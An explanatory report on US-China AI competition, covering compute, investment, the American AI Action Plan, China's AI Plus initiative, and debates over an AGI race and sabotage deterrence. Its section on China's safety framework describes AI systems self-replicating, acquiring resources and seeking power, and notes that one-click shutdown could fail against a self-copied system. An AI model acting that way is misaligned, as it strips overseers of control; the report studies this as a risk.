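# US-China competition over AI in propaganda, cyberattacks and synthetic biology

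## The United States, China and what they are competing over

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat AI as a source of national power. Their competition involves chips, electricity, researchers, investment and regulation, and private companies carry out most of it. Part of it concerns weapons, and much of it concerns software that writes persuasive text, finds flaws in other software or helps to design proteins. That software is relevant to propaganda, cyberattacks and synthetic biology, which is the design and construction of genetic material and living things.

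The two governments compete and negotiate at the same time. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration announced rules to stop Chinese companies from getting access to advanced American AI chips through data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days later Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked that the two countries coordinate on the safety risks of AI and keep the technology under human control.

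### The companies and the state bodies

Five American companies matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and also builds AI models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok and now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX.

The Chinese companies are a more mixed group. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, Alibaba is an online retailer and cloud provider, and Xiaomi makes phones and cars. Moonshot, Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.ai) and MiniMax are start-ups that sell to different customers. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that most of Zhipu's customer-facing vacancies were for selling to businesses, while those of MiniMax and Moonshot were mostly for marketing. Other companies are still entering the field, including Meituan, a food-delivery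 platform that claims it trained a large model entirely on Chinese-made processors (Fortune, 2026).

The American companies are far richer. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

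In the United States, the White House sets policy, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips companies may export. The Department of Defense buys AI, and its budget request for it rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Congress has commissions on China and on biotechnology, which can only make recommendations. In China, the Communist Party's leadership sets the direction, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, issues the national plans. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates chatbots and other services open to the public. The People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, are the counterparts of the American military and intelligence agencies.

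### Frontier models, open weights, agents and AGI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the field advances. Lawmakers need a more definite test, and California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A fixed threshold becomes outdated, because a model can stay above it long after better ones have appeared.

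"General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task in different settings, producing text, images or other data, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. Models have this range because developers don't build a separate part for each task. They train the whole model on an enormous body of text and computer code to predict what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. A model that drafts product descriptions for a shop can therefore draft posts for a fake grass-roots campaign. One that can find a flaw in a program for its owner can also find it for an intruder, and one that can summarise laboratory papers can summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence service. What the model does depends on its instructions, its tools and any safeguards the developer has added. A government that buys a commercial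 model therefore also gets some intelligence capacity.

Safeguards depend heavily on who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers and can watch for misuse or shut an account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Users can then run and modify the model without restriction, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The Chinese companies named above publish the weights of many of their best models, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest ones closed.

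An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) adds that agents do this with relatively little human intervention. For example, an agent can search a network for weak points rather than just explain how to do it, as a chatbot would.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person. There is no agreed test for either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites forecasts for AGI that range from the middle of the century to "already here". The terms became more confusing in 2026, when the Trump administration began using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. VOA, the US government's broadcaster,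 now does the same, and the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries is about AI in general.

### What each country has to work with

Among the inputs to AI, the American lead is widest in computing power, which is also measured in the most detail. Analysts count it in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

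These estimates are incomplete, and most of the gaps lead to undercounting of Chinese capacity. Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries, a practice that the rules of November 2026 address. Customs records also miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China, and at the top of the range, smuggled chips would account for most of it. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound for similar reasons.

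Comparing chips by peak computing speed understates the American lead because it leaves out memory, which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, is short of. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. The United States still leads even after generous corrections for smuggling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* judges that smuggled chips are unlikely to add up to the millions that China would need to narrow the gap much. Both countries depend on Taiwan, where a single company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

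China has an advantage in electricity, generating roughly twice as much as the United States. But national output includes power for steelworks and homes, so it is a poor measure of how much reaches AI chips. The Horinger site has 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, puts the capacity of AI data centres worldwide at 29.6 gigawatts. Spare power helps a country develop AI only to the extent that it has chips to use that power, and China currently doesn't have enough.

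Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of 23 to one that The Next Web (2026) takes from the same Stanford survey. China's state guidance funds, public money that officials steer into favoured industries, complicate the comparison, as CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* points out. American public money is small beside American private money. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. The ratio for public and private money combined is therefore probably well below 23 to one, though nobody has published a reliable figure.

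The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the latest year alone, according to Stanford HAI. That figure doesn't measure how good the researchers are or how many work on frontier models. China leads in AI publications, citations and patents, and its share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. Publication and citation counts leave out unpublished work, and the American companies with the strongest models now withhold basic facts about how they trained them.

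Stanford HAI's survey lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, are historically significant or are highly cited. The count gives minor releases the same weight as flagship models, and a model with authors in both countries can count twice. The Next Web reported that China's total had doubled from 15 in a year, which conflicts with the survey's finding that releases fell in every major region. The likely explanation is that Epoch keeps adding older models to its database, so totals from different editions of the survey aren't comparable.

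The United States has an advantage over China in chips and money, but little of it shows up in the most quoted measure of results. As of March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI. That score comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and ordinary users' preferences are weak evidence of a model's skill in hacking or biology.

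### Three things "the AI race" can mean

The United States and China are competing in at least three AI contests, with different leaders and finishing lines, though politicians and executives speak of one race. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

One contest is to build AGI first. The reasoning is that AGI could take over the work of improving AI, so a short lead would grow into a lasting and perhaps decisive one. This contest has a finish line in principle, but people disagree about what would count as AGI. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, calls the United States "obsessed" with this contest. The most important inputs are computing power and frontier researchers, and the United States leads in both.

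Another contest, with no end point, is over diffusion, the spread of AI into use across an economy and a state. The research centre of JPMorganChase sees the American government betting on the most advanced models and the Chinese government on cheap, adequate models deployed at scale. Which country is ahead depends on the measure. Microsoft's researchers estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI, which CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* converts into about 58 million Americans and 150 million Chinese. Another measure is use abroad. On OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models, the Chinese share rose from around 20% to 48% in the year to June 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*. However, OpenRouter's customers are a self-selected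 group, and cheap models can win a large share of use while earning little.

The contest for military or intelligence advantage is a separate one. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a 2025 American essay, lists bringing AI into national security organisations as a different race from innovation. This distinction is sensible because a country with the best models can still take years to get them to its analysts, while a rival can download an open-weight model and start using it at once. No public statistic tracks this contest, and budget requests show only what an army hopes to spend.

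Competing in any of these is also different from racing in the stricter sense of accepting more risk to develop or deploy AI before a rival. A company can try hard to beat its competitors and still finish its safety tests. A claim that competition between the two countries leads to racing therefore needs separate evidence.

### Why propaganda, cyber operations and synthetic biology belong together

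The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review backed by more than 30 countries, groups influence, cyberattacks and biological risks under malicious use. There are further reasons to group them when considering competition between rival states.

The methods used in propaganda, cyberattacks and synthetic biology all have valuable civilian uses. Marketing and public health campaigns use persuasion techniques too. Security teams look for the same flaws as intruders. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* notes, citing the report, that restricting harmful cyber uses of AI can also slow defenders. A laboratory that designs proteins for medicines has much of the knowledge it would need to design harmful ones.

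A state can also run fake accounts or break into another country's networks without starting a war. It can deny everything and expect no armed reply. Biology fits this pattern less well, because anyone would consider the release of an engineered pathogen an attack. But a state can stay below the threshold of war while it does research, accumulates know-how and builds an industrial lead in biotechnology that a government might later turn to other ends.

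Outsiders struggle to count or verify either country's capabilities in these areas. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues write. Epoch AI can estimate the size of the Horinger data centre from satellite pictures of its buildings and cooling towers, but the pictures can't show whether the chips inside are running a shopping assistant or testing intrusion tools. Influence operations work by hiding who is behind them. A victim of a cyber intrusion may enter a crisis without knowing that an adversary is already inside its systems. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Each government therefore has to guess at the other's abilities, and cautious officials tend to overestimate them.

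### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- 2018 and 2019: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (then Facebook) warns the US Senate that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones pull ahead, and the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, cites China's ambitions when he asks technology companies to work with the military, as Transformer recounts.
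- October 2022: the United States launches its export controls on advanced AI chips.
- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes R1, an open-weight model. In February it briefly matches the top American model, by Stanford HAI's reckoning.
- July and August 2025: the Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, and a month later the State Council publishes the AI Plus initiative.
- December 2025 and January 2026: Trump announces that he will permit sales to China of the H200, a powerful chip from an older Nvidia generation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rule. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.
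- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- September 2026: they meet in Washington, and the two governments agree to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents.
- November 2026: Washington restricts remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatens countermeasures the next day. Trump and Xi meet for the third time that year, in Shenzhen, with a fourth meeting expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

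## Two national plans: the US AI Action Plan and China's AI Plus initiative

The United States and China each published a national plan for AI in the summer of 2025. The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. China's State Council released *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which sets out the policy known as AI Plus, on 26 August. The American plan covers nearly all of AI policy, from power stations to export controls, and names China as a rival. AI Plus orders officials to get AI into use and mentions no rival. China's positions on international rules and on safety are in two other documents from the same months, so a fair comparison needs all four documents.

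Neither plan is a law. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), calls the American goals nonbinding. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* reports that the plan contains 90 policy actions and that the administration released three executive orders alongside it. China's State Council addressed AI Plus to every ministry and provincial government and told them to produce "tangible results". It put the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, in charge of coordination.

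### What the White House wants to win

The White House states its aim as "global dominance" in AI, mostly so that the US can set standards. It argues that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. That ecosystem consists of the chips, models and applications that other countries build on. The White House compares this to the space race, but the comparison is poor because the moon landing could not be undone, whereas a country with the largest AI ecosystem can lose that position within a few years.

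The plan has three pillars. The first, innovation, covers deregulation, research and the adoption of AI by companies, agencies and the armed forces. The second, infrastructure, covers data centres, chip factories and electricity. The White House admits that American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has expanded its grid quickly. The third, diplomacy and security, combines selling American chips, models and software to allies with keeping advanced chips away from adversaries. The White House expects countries that can't buy American AI to buy from rivals and come to depend on them.

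Much of the first pillar is about removing rules. Trump had already revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The plan calls for a search of all federal regulations for any that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations for legal theories that burden it. Agencies that fund AI work would consider a state's AI laws before giving it money. The White House adds that the federal government shouldn't interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it doesn't explain how to tell these from burdensome ones, so a state legislature can't know in advance whether a new law would reduce the state's funding. For data centres, the proposals include exemptions from environmental review, lighter rules under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts, and building sites on federal land.

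### Testing, DNA orders and Chinese models

The plan also gives the government new safety work, most of it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Law & AI notes that CAISI, a Commerce Department body, was formerly called the AI Safety Institute. CAISI would work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

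The White House justifies these tests partly by arguing that, because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. Testing an American model would then also help predict the risks of a Chinese one. This reasoning is sound, but the forecast is less useful if the American lead is short, because that leaves little time to prepare. The plan sets no threshold at which a model would count as too dangerous, and it gives CAISI no power to delay a release.

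The White House expects AI to become more useful for both cyberattack and cyberdefence, but its cyber recommendations deal only with defence. The main one is to set up a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure would share information about AI-related threats.

The White House is removing rules in other areas, but it proposes a new one for biology. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer is who they claim to be. The White House would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy only from suppliers that make both checks, and it wants to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also wants suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, which would make it harder for a customer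 refused by one supplier to buy from another. The requirement wouldn't apply to private laboratories that take no federal money.

The US plan's passages on ideology concern the content of AI models' answers. CAISI would study Chinese frontier models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish its findings "as appropriate". Federal agencies would buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". The National Institute of Standards and Technology would delete references to misinformation, diversity policies and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. The plan makes no recommendation on foreign governments' use of AI to run fake accounts. Its section on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings and images) is about evidence in court.

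### AI Plus and its targets

China's State Council names six fields for AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The measures include farm drones, virtual teachers, health assistants and companionship for the elderly. The stated purpose is economic growth and "Chinese-style modernization". In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan and Singer (2025) add that AI could help with China's persistent problems of falling prices and an ageing population.

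The headline targets are for the penetration rate of "smart terminal devices" and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The State Council doesn't say what the percentages are of, so officials will probably be able to declare success regardless. If they are of people who use AI, Microsoft's estimate implies that China is far from reaching the targets. But the State Council's examples of smart terminals include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and watches. If owning one of those is enough, China could reach 70% largely through people replacing old phones.

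China's ministries have since written plans for particular industries. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), also translated by CSET, provides for research platforms and training bases in the energy sector.

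In the section on governance, the State Council makes two requests that have little to do with productivity. It asks officials to improve their ability to use AI "in maintaining and shaping national security", and it asks for faster use of AI in "cyberspace governance", including "precise identification of information" and "real-time risk handling". In China, governing cyberspace includes controlling what people can read and post, so the second request is probably in part for better censorship tools. The State Council gives no details of either request.

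### China's proposals for the world and its list of dangers

Three days after the American plan came out, China presented its own international programme at a conference in Shanghai. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI an "international public good" and lists 13 areas for cooperation. The ministry wants governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers", of which American export controls are the obvious example, and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for setting rules. The White House, by contrast, says AI proposals from bodies such as the United Nations have too often been burdensome, vague or open to influence by Chinese companies, and it wants American diplomats to counter that influence.

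The ministry's section on safety calls for risk assessments, testing and shared information about emergencies. It also mentions "misuse and abuse" of AI but names no particular kind, such as AI-assisted hacking or biological weapons. On 17 July 2026 the planning commission and other departments continued the programme with a plan for international cooperation, which covers data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

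The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, covers the dangers. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China published it, one that writes technical standards and one that responds to computer emergencies. Experts from Alibaba, Huawei, universities and state laboratories contributed. The framework is non-binding guidance, as Sheehan and Singer explain.

The framework uses much stronger language than either national plan. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes its warning that AI could help terrorists to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Another passage raises the possibility of sudden leaps in intelligence, with systems "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power". Sheehan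 and Singer describe the proposed remedies, which include keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and building in "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Developers can already follow the advice about training data, but the one-click control is less convincing because a system that had copied itself onto other computers could keep running after the original machine was switched off.

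The framework also conflicts with AI Plus over open models. It warns that they will make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", yet the State Council wants more open models and encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to them. The framework's only remedy is for developers to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others built on it. The White House also promotes open-weight models, for their "geostrategic value", and the Action Plan's section on them doesn't mention misuse. Both governments want other countries to build on their open models, which gives each a reason to say little about the risks.

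There are still good reasons to take the framework seriously. Sheehan and Singer judge that its main audience is domestic, and they expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. The standards committee published a draft list of standards four months after the first version of the framework, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in effect. However, Sheehan and Singer also find that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk. State researchers describe development and managing risk as compatible. In January 2026, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a report on AI safety governance from CAICT, a government research academy, called for a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel" of AI Plus.

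### The four documents side by side

| | White House: AI Action Plan | China's State Council: AI Plus | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs: governance plan | Safety framework 2.0, from Sheehan and Singer and Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and ideology | Buy only unbiased models; check Chinese models for Party messages. **Silent** on fake accounts | AI for governing cyberspace; more Chinese cultural content. **Silent** on influence operations | Less algorithmic bias; respect for sovereignty. **Silent** on propaganda | Harmful content; labels on AI-generated material; deepfake detection |
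| Cyber | Test models for cyberattack risk; share threat information. **Silent** on American attacks | Secure models, data and infrastructure. **Silent** on attacks | Data security. **Silent** on attacks | Flaws in open models that spread to products built on them |
| Biotechnology | Automated laboratories; genome data; DNA screening; tests for weapons risk | Biomanufacturing; crop and livestock breeding. **Silent** on weapons | **Silent**, apart from health care and biodiversity | Knowledge of biological weapons; ethics of wider access to genetic information |
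| Economic use | Faster adoption at home; exports to allies | The main subject: 70% by 2027, 90% by 2030 | Adoption in all industries; help for developing countries | Falling demand for labour; strain on power, land and water |
| Loss of control | Research on understanding and controlling models. **Silent** on AI escaping control | AI should be "controllable". **Silent** on AI escaping control | "Controllability", undefined | Self-replication and power-seeking; emergency shut-offs |

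Both national plans treat biotechnology as a source of economic strength. The White House wants to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land, partly to train future biological models, and the State Council lists biomanufacturing with quantum technology and 6G as fields to develop together with AI. The American plan also covers the dangers of biology. China's plan omits them, but a guidance document from lower-ranking technical bodies addresses them.

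Neither government claims to use AI offensively in propaganda or hacking. States rarely announce such programmes, so the absence of such claims in the first two rows of the table is weak evidence of restraint.

### Does Washington seek AGI, and Beijing application?

The published plans give more support to the popular claim that the Chinese government is pursuing practical uses of AI than to the accompanying claim that the American government is pursuing AGI. Kyle Chan and JPMorganChase's researchers take a similar view of the two governments' aims.

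The White House opens the first pillar of the US AI Action Plan by stating that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and must also lead in applying them. It calls for research into "new and transformative paradigms" in AI and asks intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects, but the plan does not use the terms AGI or superintelligence. The White House argues that the bottleneck is "not necessarily the availability of models" but slow adoption, especially in large organisations. It makes the point more plainly in its summary of the plan on a government website: "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth".

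The plan's recommendations also emphasize adoption. The three sections on adoption by the economy, the government and the armed forces contain 15 recommended actions in total, while the section on advancing the science of AI contains one. This count is a crude measure, since one action can cost more than ten others, but it suggests that the plan is not mainly about AGI.

However, the American government doesn't need to order anyone to build AGI. Private companies are already spending far more on frontier models than it could, and the most useful things it can do for them are to speed up permits, find electricity and limit their rivals' access to chips. The plan includes all three. A government that badly wanted AGI and trusted its companies to build it could have written much the same plan. The plan shows that AGI isn't Washington's declared goal, but officials may still privately expect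 American companies to build it.

AI Plus focuses mainly on adoption. All its numerical targets are for adoption, five of its six fields are mainly about using AI in the economy or the state, and it doesn't mention AGI. But China's State Council also asks for basic research on AI theory, "underlying model architecture innovation", better AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A country that only wanted to apply other people's models would have little use for new architectures, so Beijing appears to want strong models as well as wide use.

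Of the four documents, the Chinese safety framework comes closest to describing superintelligence, in its passage about machines competing with humanity for control. It presents this as a danger to prevent. The warning shows that experts close to the government take the possibility seriously, but it does not imply that China has a secret project to build such a system.

### How far the plans reveal priorities

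Neither national plan attaches a sum of money to any measure, so both are a weaker guide to what each government will do than a budget would be. The White House can recommend programmes, but Congress decides whether to pay for most of them. China's State Council asks for more fiscal support and "patient capital" but leaves others to decide the amounts. US federal spending on AI is small compared with private investment, so the American plan for "global dominance" relies mostly on private money.

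The US plan has been a mixed guide to later policy. It describes denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security", yet five months later Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 chip to China. This broke no recommendation, because the plan proposes enforcing controls and extending them to parts for chip-making machines but never lists which chips to ban. Still, it would have surprised anyone who had relied on the plan to predict policy. The rules of November 2026 against Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres were in line with what the plan would have led readers to expect. The plan gave no reason to expect the agreement of September 2026 to keep talking with Beijing about AI, since it doesn't propose such talks.

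AI Plus has been a better guide so far, but only in that ministries have followed it with plans for particular industries. Those plans are evidence of official effort, but little evidence that factories use AI more than they otherwise would. Local officials with targets to meet also have an incentive to overstate AI use.

The published plans are least informative about military and intelligence work. The White House plan discusses it in general terms, proposing secure data centres for the armed forces and spy agencies, priority access to commercial computing in an emergency, and regular comparisons of how far American and foreign security services have adopted AI. Those comparisons will presumably be secret. AI Plus doesn't mention the People's Liberation Army. The army answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission rather than to the State Council, so its plans would be unlikely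 to appear in a State Council document.

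## The proposal for a US AGI project and the dispute over whether there is a race

Neither national plan sets out to build AGI. But in November 2024, eight months before the American plan appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during World War II. The proposal is the first of ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted to approve.

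### What the USCC proposed and what came of it

The commissioners wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that they left the rest of the design to the executive branch. Their definition of AGI was inconsistent because it covered systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains but also described them as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that equalled skilled people would meet the first part but not the second, so Congress couldn't have known when the programme had succeeded.

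The report's evidence about China doesn't match the urgency of the proposal. Its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), says China has had "mixed success" in the main parts of AI and that the United States leads in advanced chips, total computing power and models. It cites an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. It also covers China's 2017 plan, state investment and military interest in AI. But the commissioners mention AGI only where they recommend racing to it, and they offer no public evidence that Beijing is trying to build it.

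One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", in a story that ThePrint carried. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the American military. The commissioners had received classified briefings and could put findings in a secret annex, so they may have known more than they published.

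Kuiken gave a different justification, telling Axios that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they had thought. This argument for precaution would apply equally if China were ahead, behind or not trying, so it can't show that there is a race. Whether the precaution is worthwhile also depends on how dangerous the project itself would be. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one.

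Two years later there is no public sign of such a programme. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compares to the Manhattan Project, according to BrianFagioli's *Trump Launches Genesis Mission, a Manhattan Project-Level AI Push*. It combines government supercomputers, laboratories and data to speed up research in fields such as fusion and microelectronics. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) presents it as AI for science and doesn't describe it as an AGI project. The $5 billion is about half of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter of 2026.

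The visible result in Congress is a committee to study AI, which is a long way from racing to build AGI. A Senate bill would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon by April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense*. The defence act of December 2025 instead provides for an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" by the same date. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, its tasks include assessing where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, and reporting to Congress by 31 January 2027. The matching deadlines suggest that the bill's supporters got their committee without the term AGI in its name.

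### The case for getting there first

The argument for an American project is that a short lead in AGI would become a lasting one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, which would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He argues that the democracies have to build it first, because China will also try and a world under the Chinese Communist Party would be far worse than one under democracies.

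Aschenbrenner also argues that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of the extra time to make superintelligence safe, which it couldn't do in a close race. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting American safety rules or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to improve safety.

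Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure the supply of chips, keep chips from adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. His proposal relies less on a single moment of victory than Aschenbrenner's, but it still depends on the coalition keeping its lead. Espionage could shorten that lead, since a spy who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. By September 2026, Amodei was himself calling for a slower pace.

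### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They agree that superintelligence could be decisive, but they doubt that rivals would let any state have it alone. A government that saw a rival close to a monopoly would fear for its survival and could disable the rival's project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. Because each side knows that the other can do this, neither tries to dominate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

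The comparison is seriously flawed because nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists. A training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one for an ordinary new chatbot, so a government would have to strike on ambiguous evidence or risk waiting too long. The victim could also restore a damaged model from a backup stored elsewhere.

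Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They add that this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, and that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Covert sabotage to delay a rival therefore seems quite likely in a race, and much more likely than a stable balance in which the threat of sabotage deters both sides.

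### Diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the importance of being first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain power by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies, which takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers. In his account, the United States overtook Britain before the First World War by spreading machine tools across many industries, even though Germany was better at some of the most advanced science. His argument implies that a crash programme to build the best AI model would bring little lasting advantage, and that training people to use AI would bring more.

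The obvious objection is that AGI, unlike electricity, could do much of the engineers' work itself. Supporters of Ding's view can reply that new designs would still have to go through procurement, manufacturing and military training, and that most of these steps would remain slow even if AI planned them well. Ding's historical cases are good evidence about technologies that people had to adapt themselves, but they become less relevant the more of that adaptation AI can do.

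### The race as a story

Other writers argue that the race is largely a story. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it discourages cooperation and careful work, and that it could also start a real race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's later essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* goes further, describing the story that China is racing to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a conclusion that Rendall and colleagues quote. In April 2026, he and three co-authors published *When the Chips Are Down*, on technology companies as power brokers in the race. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that a race would have many losers and no winner.

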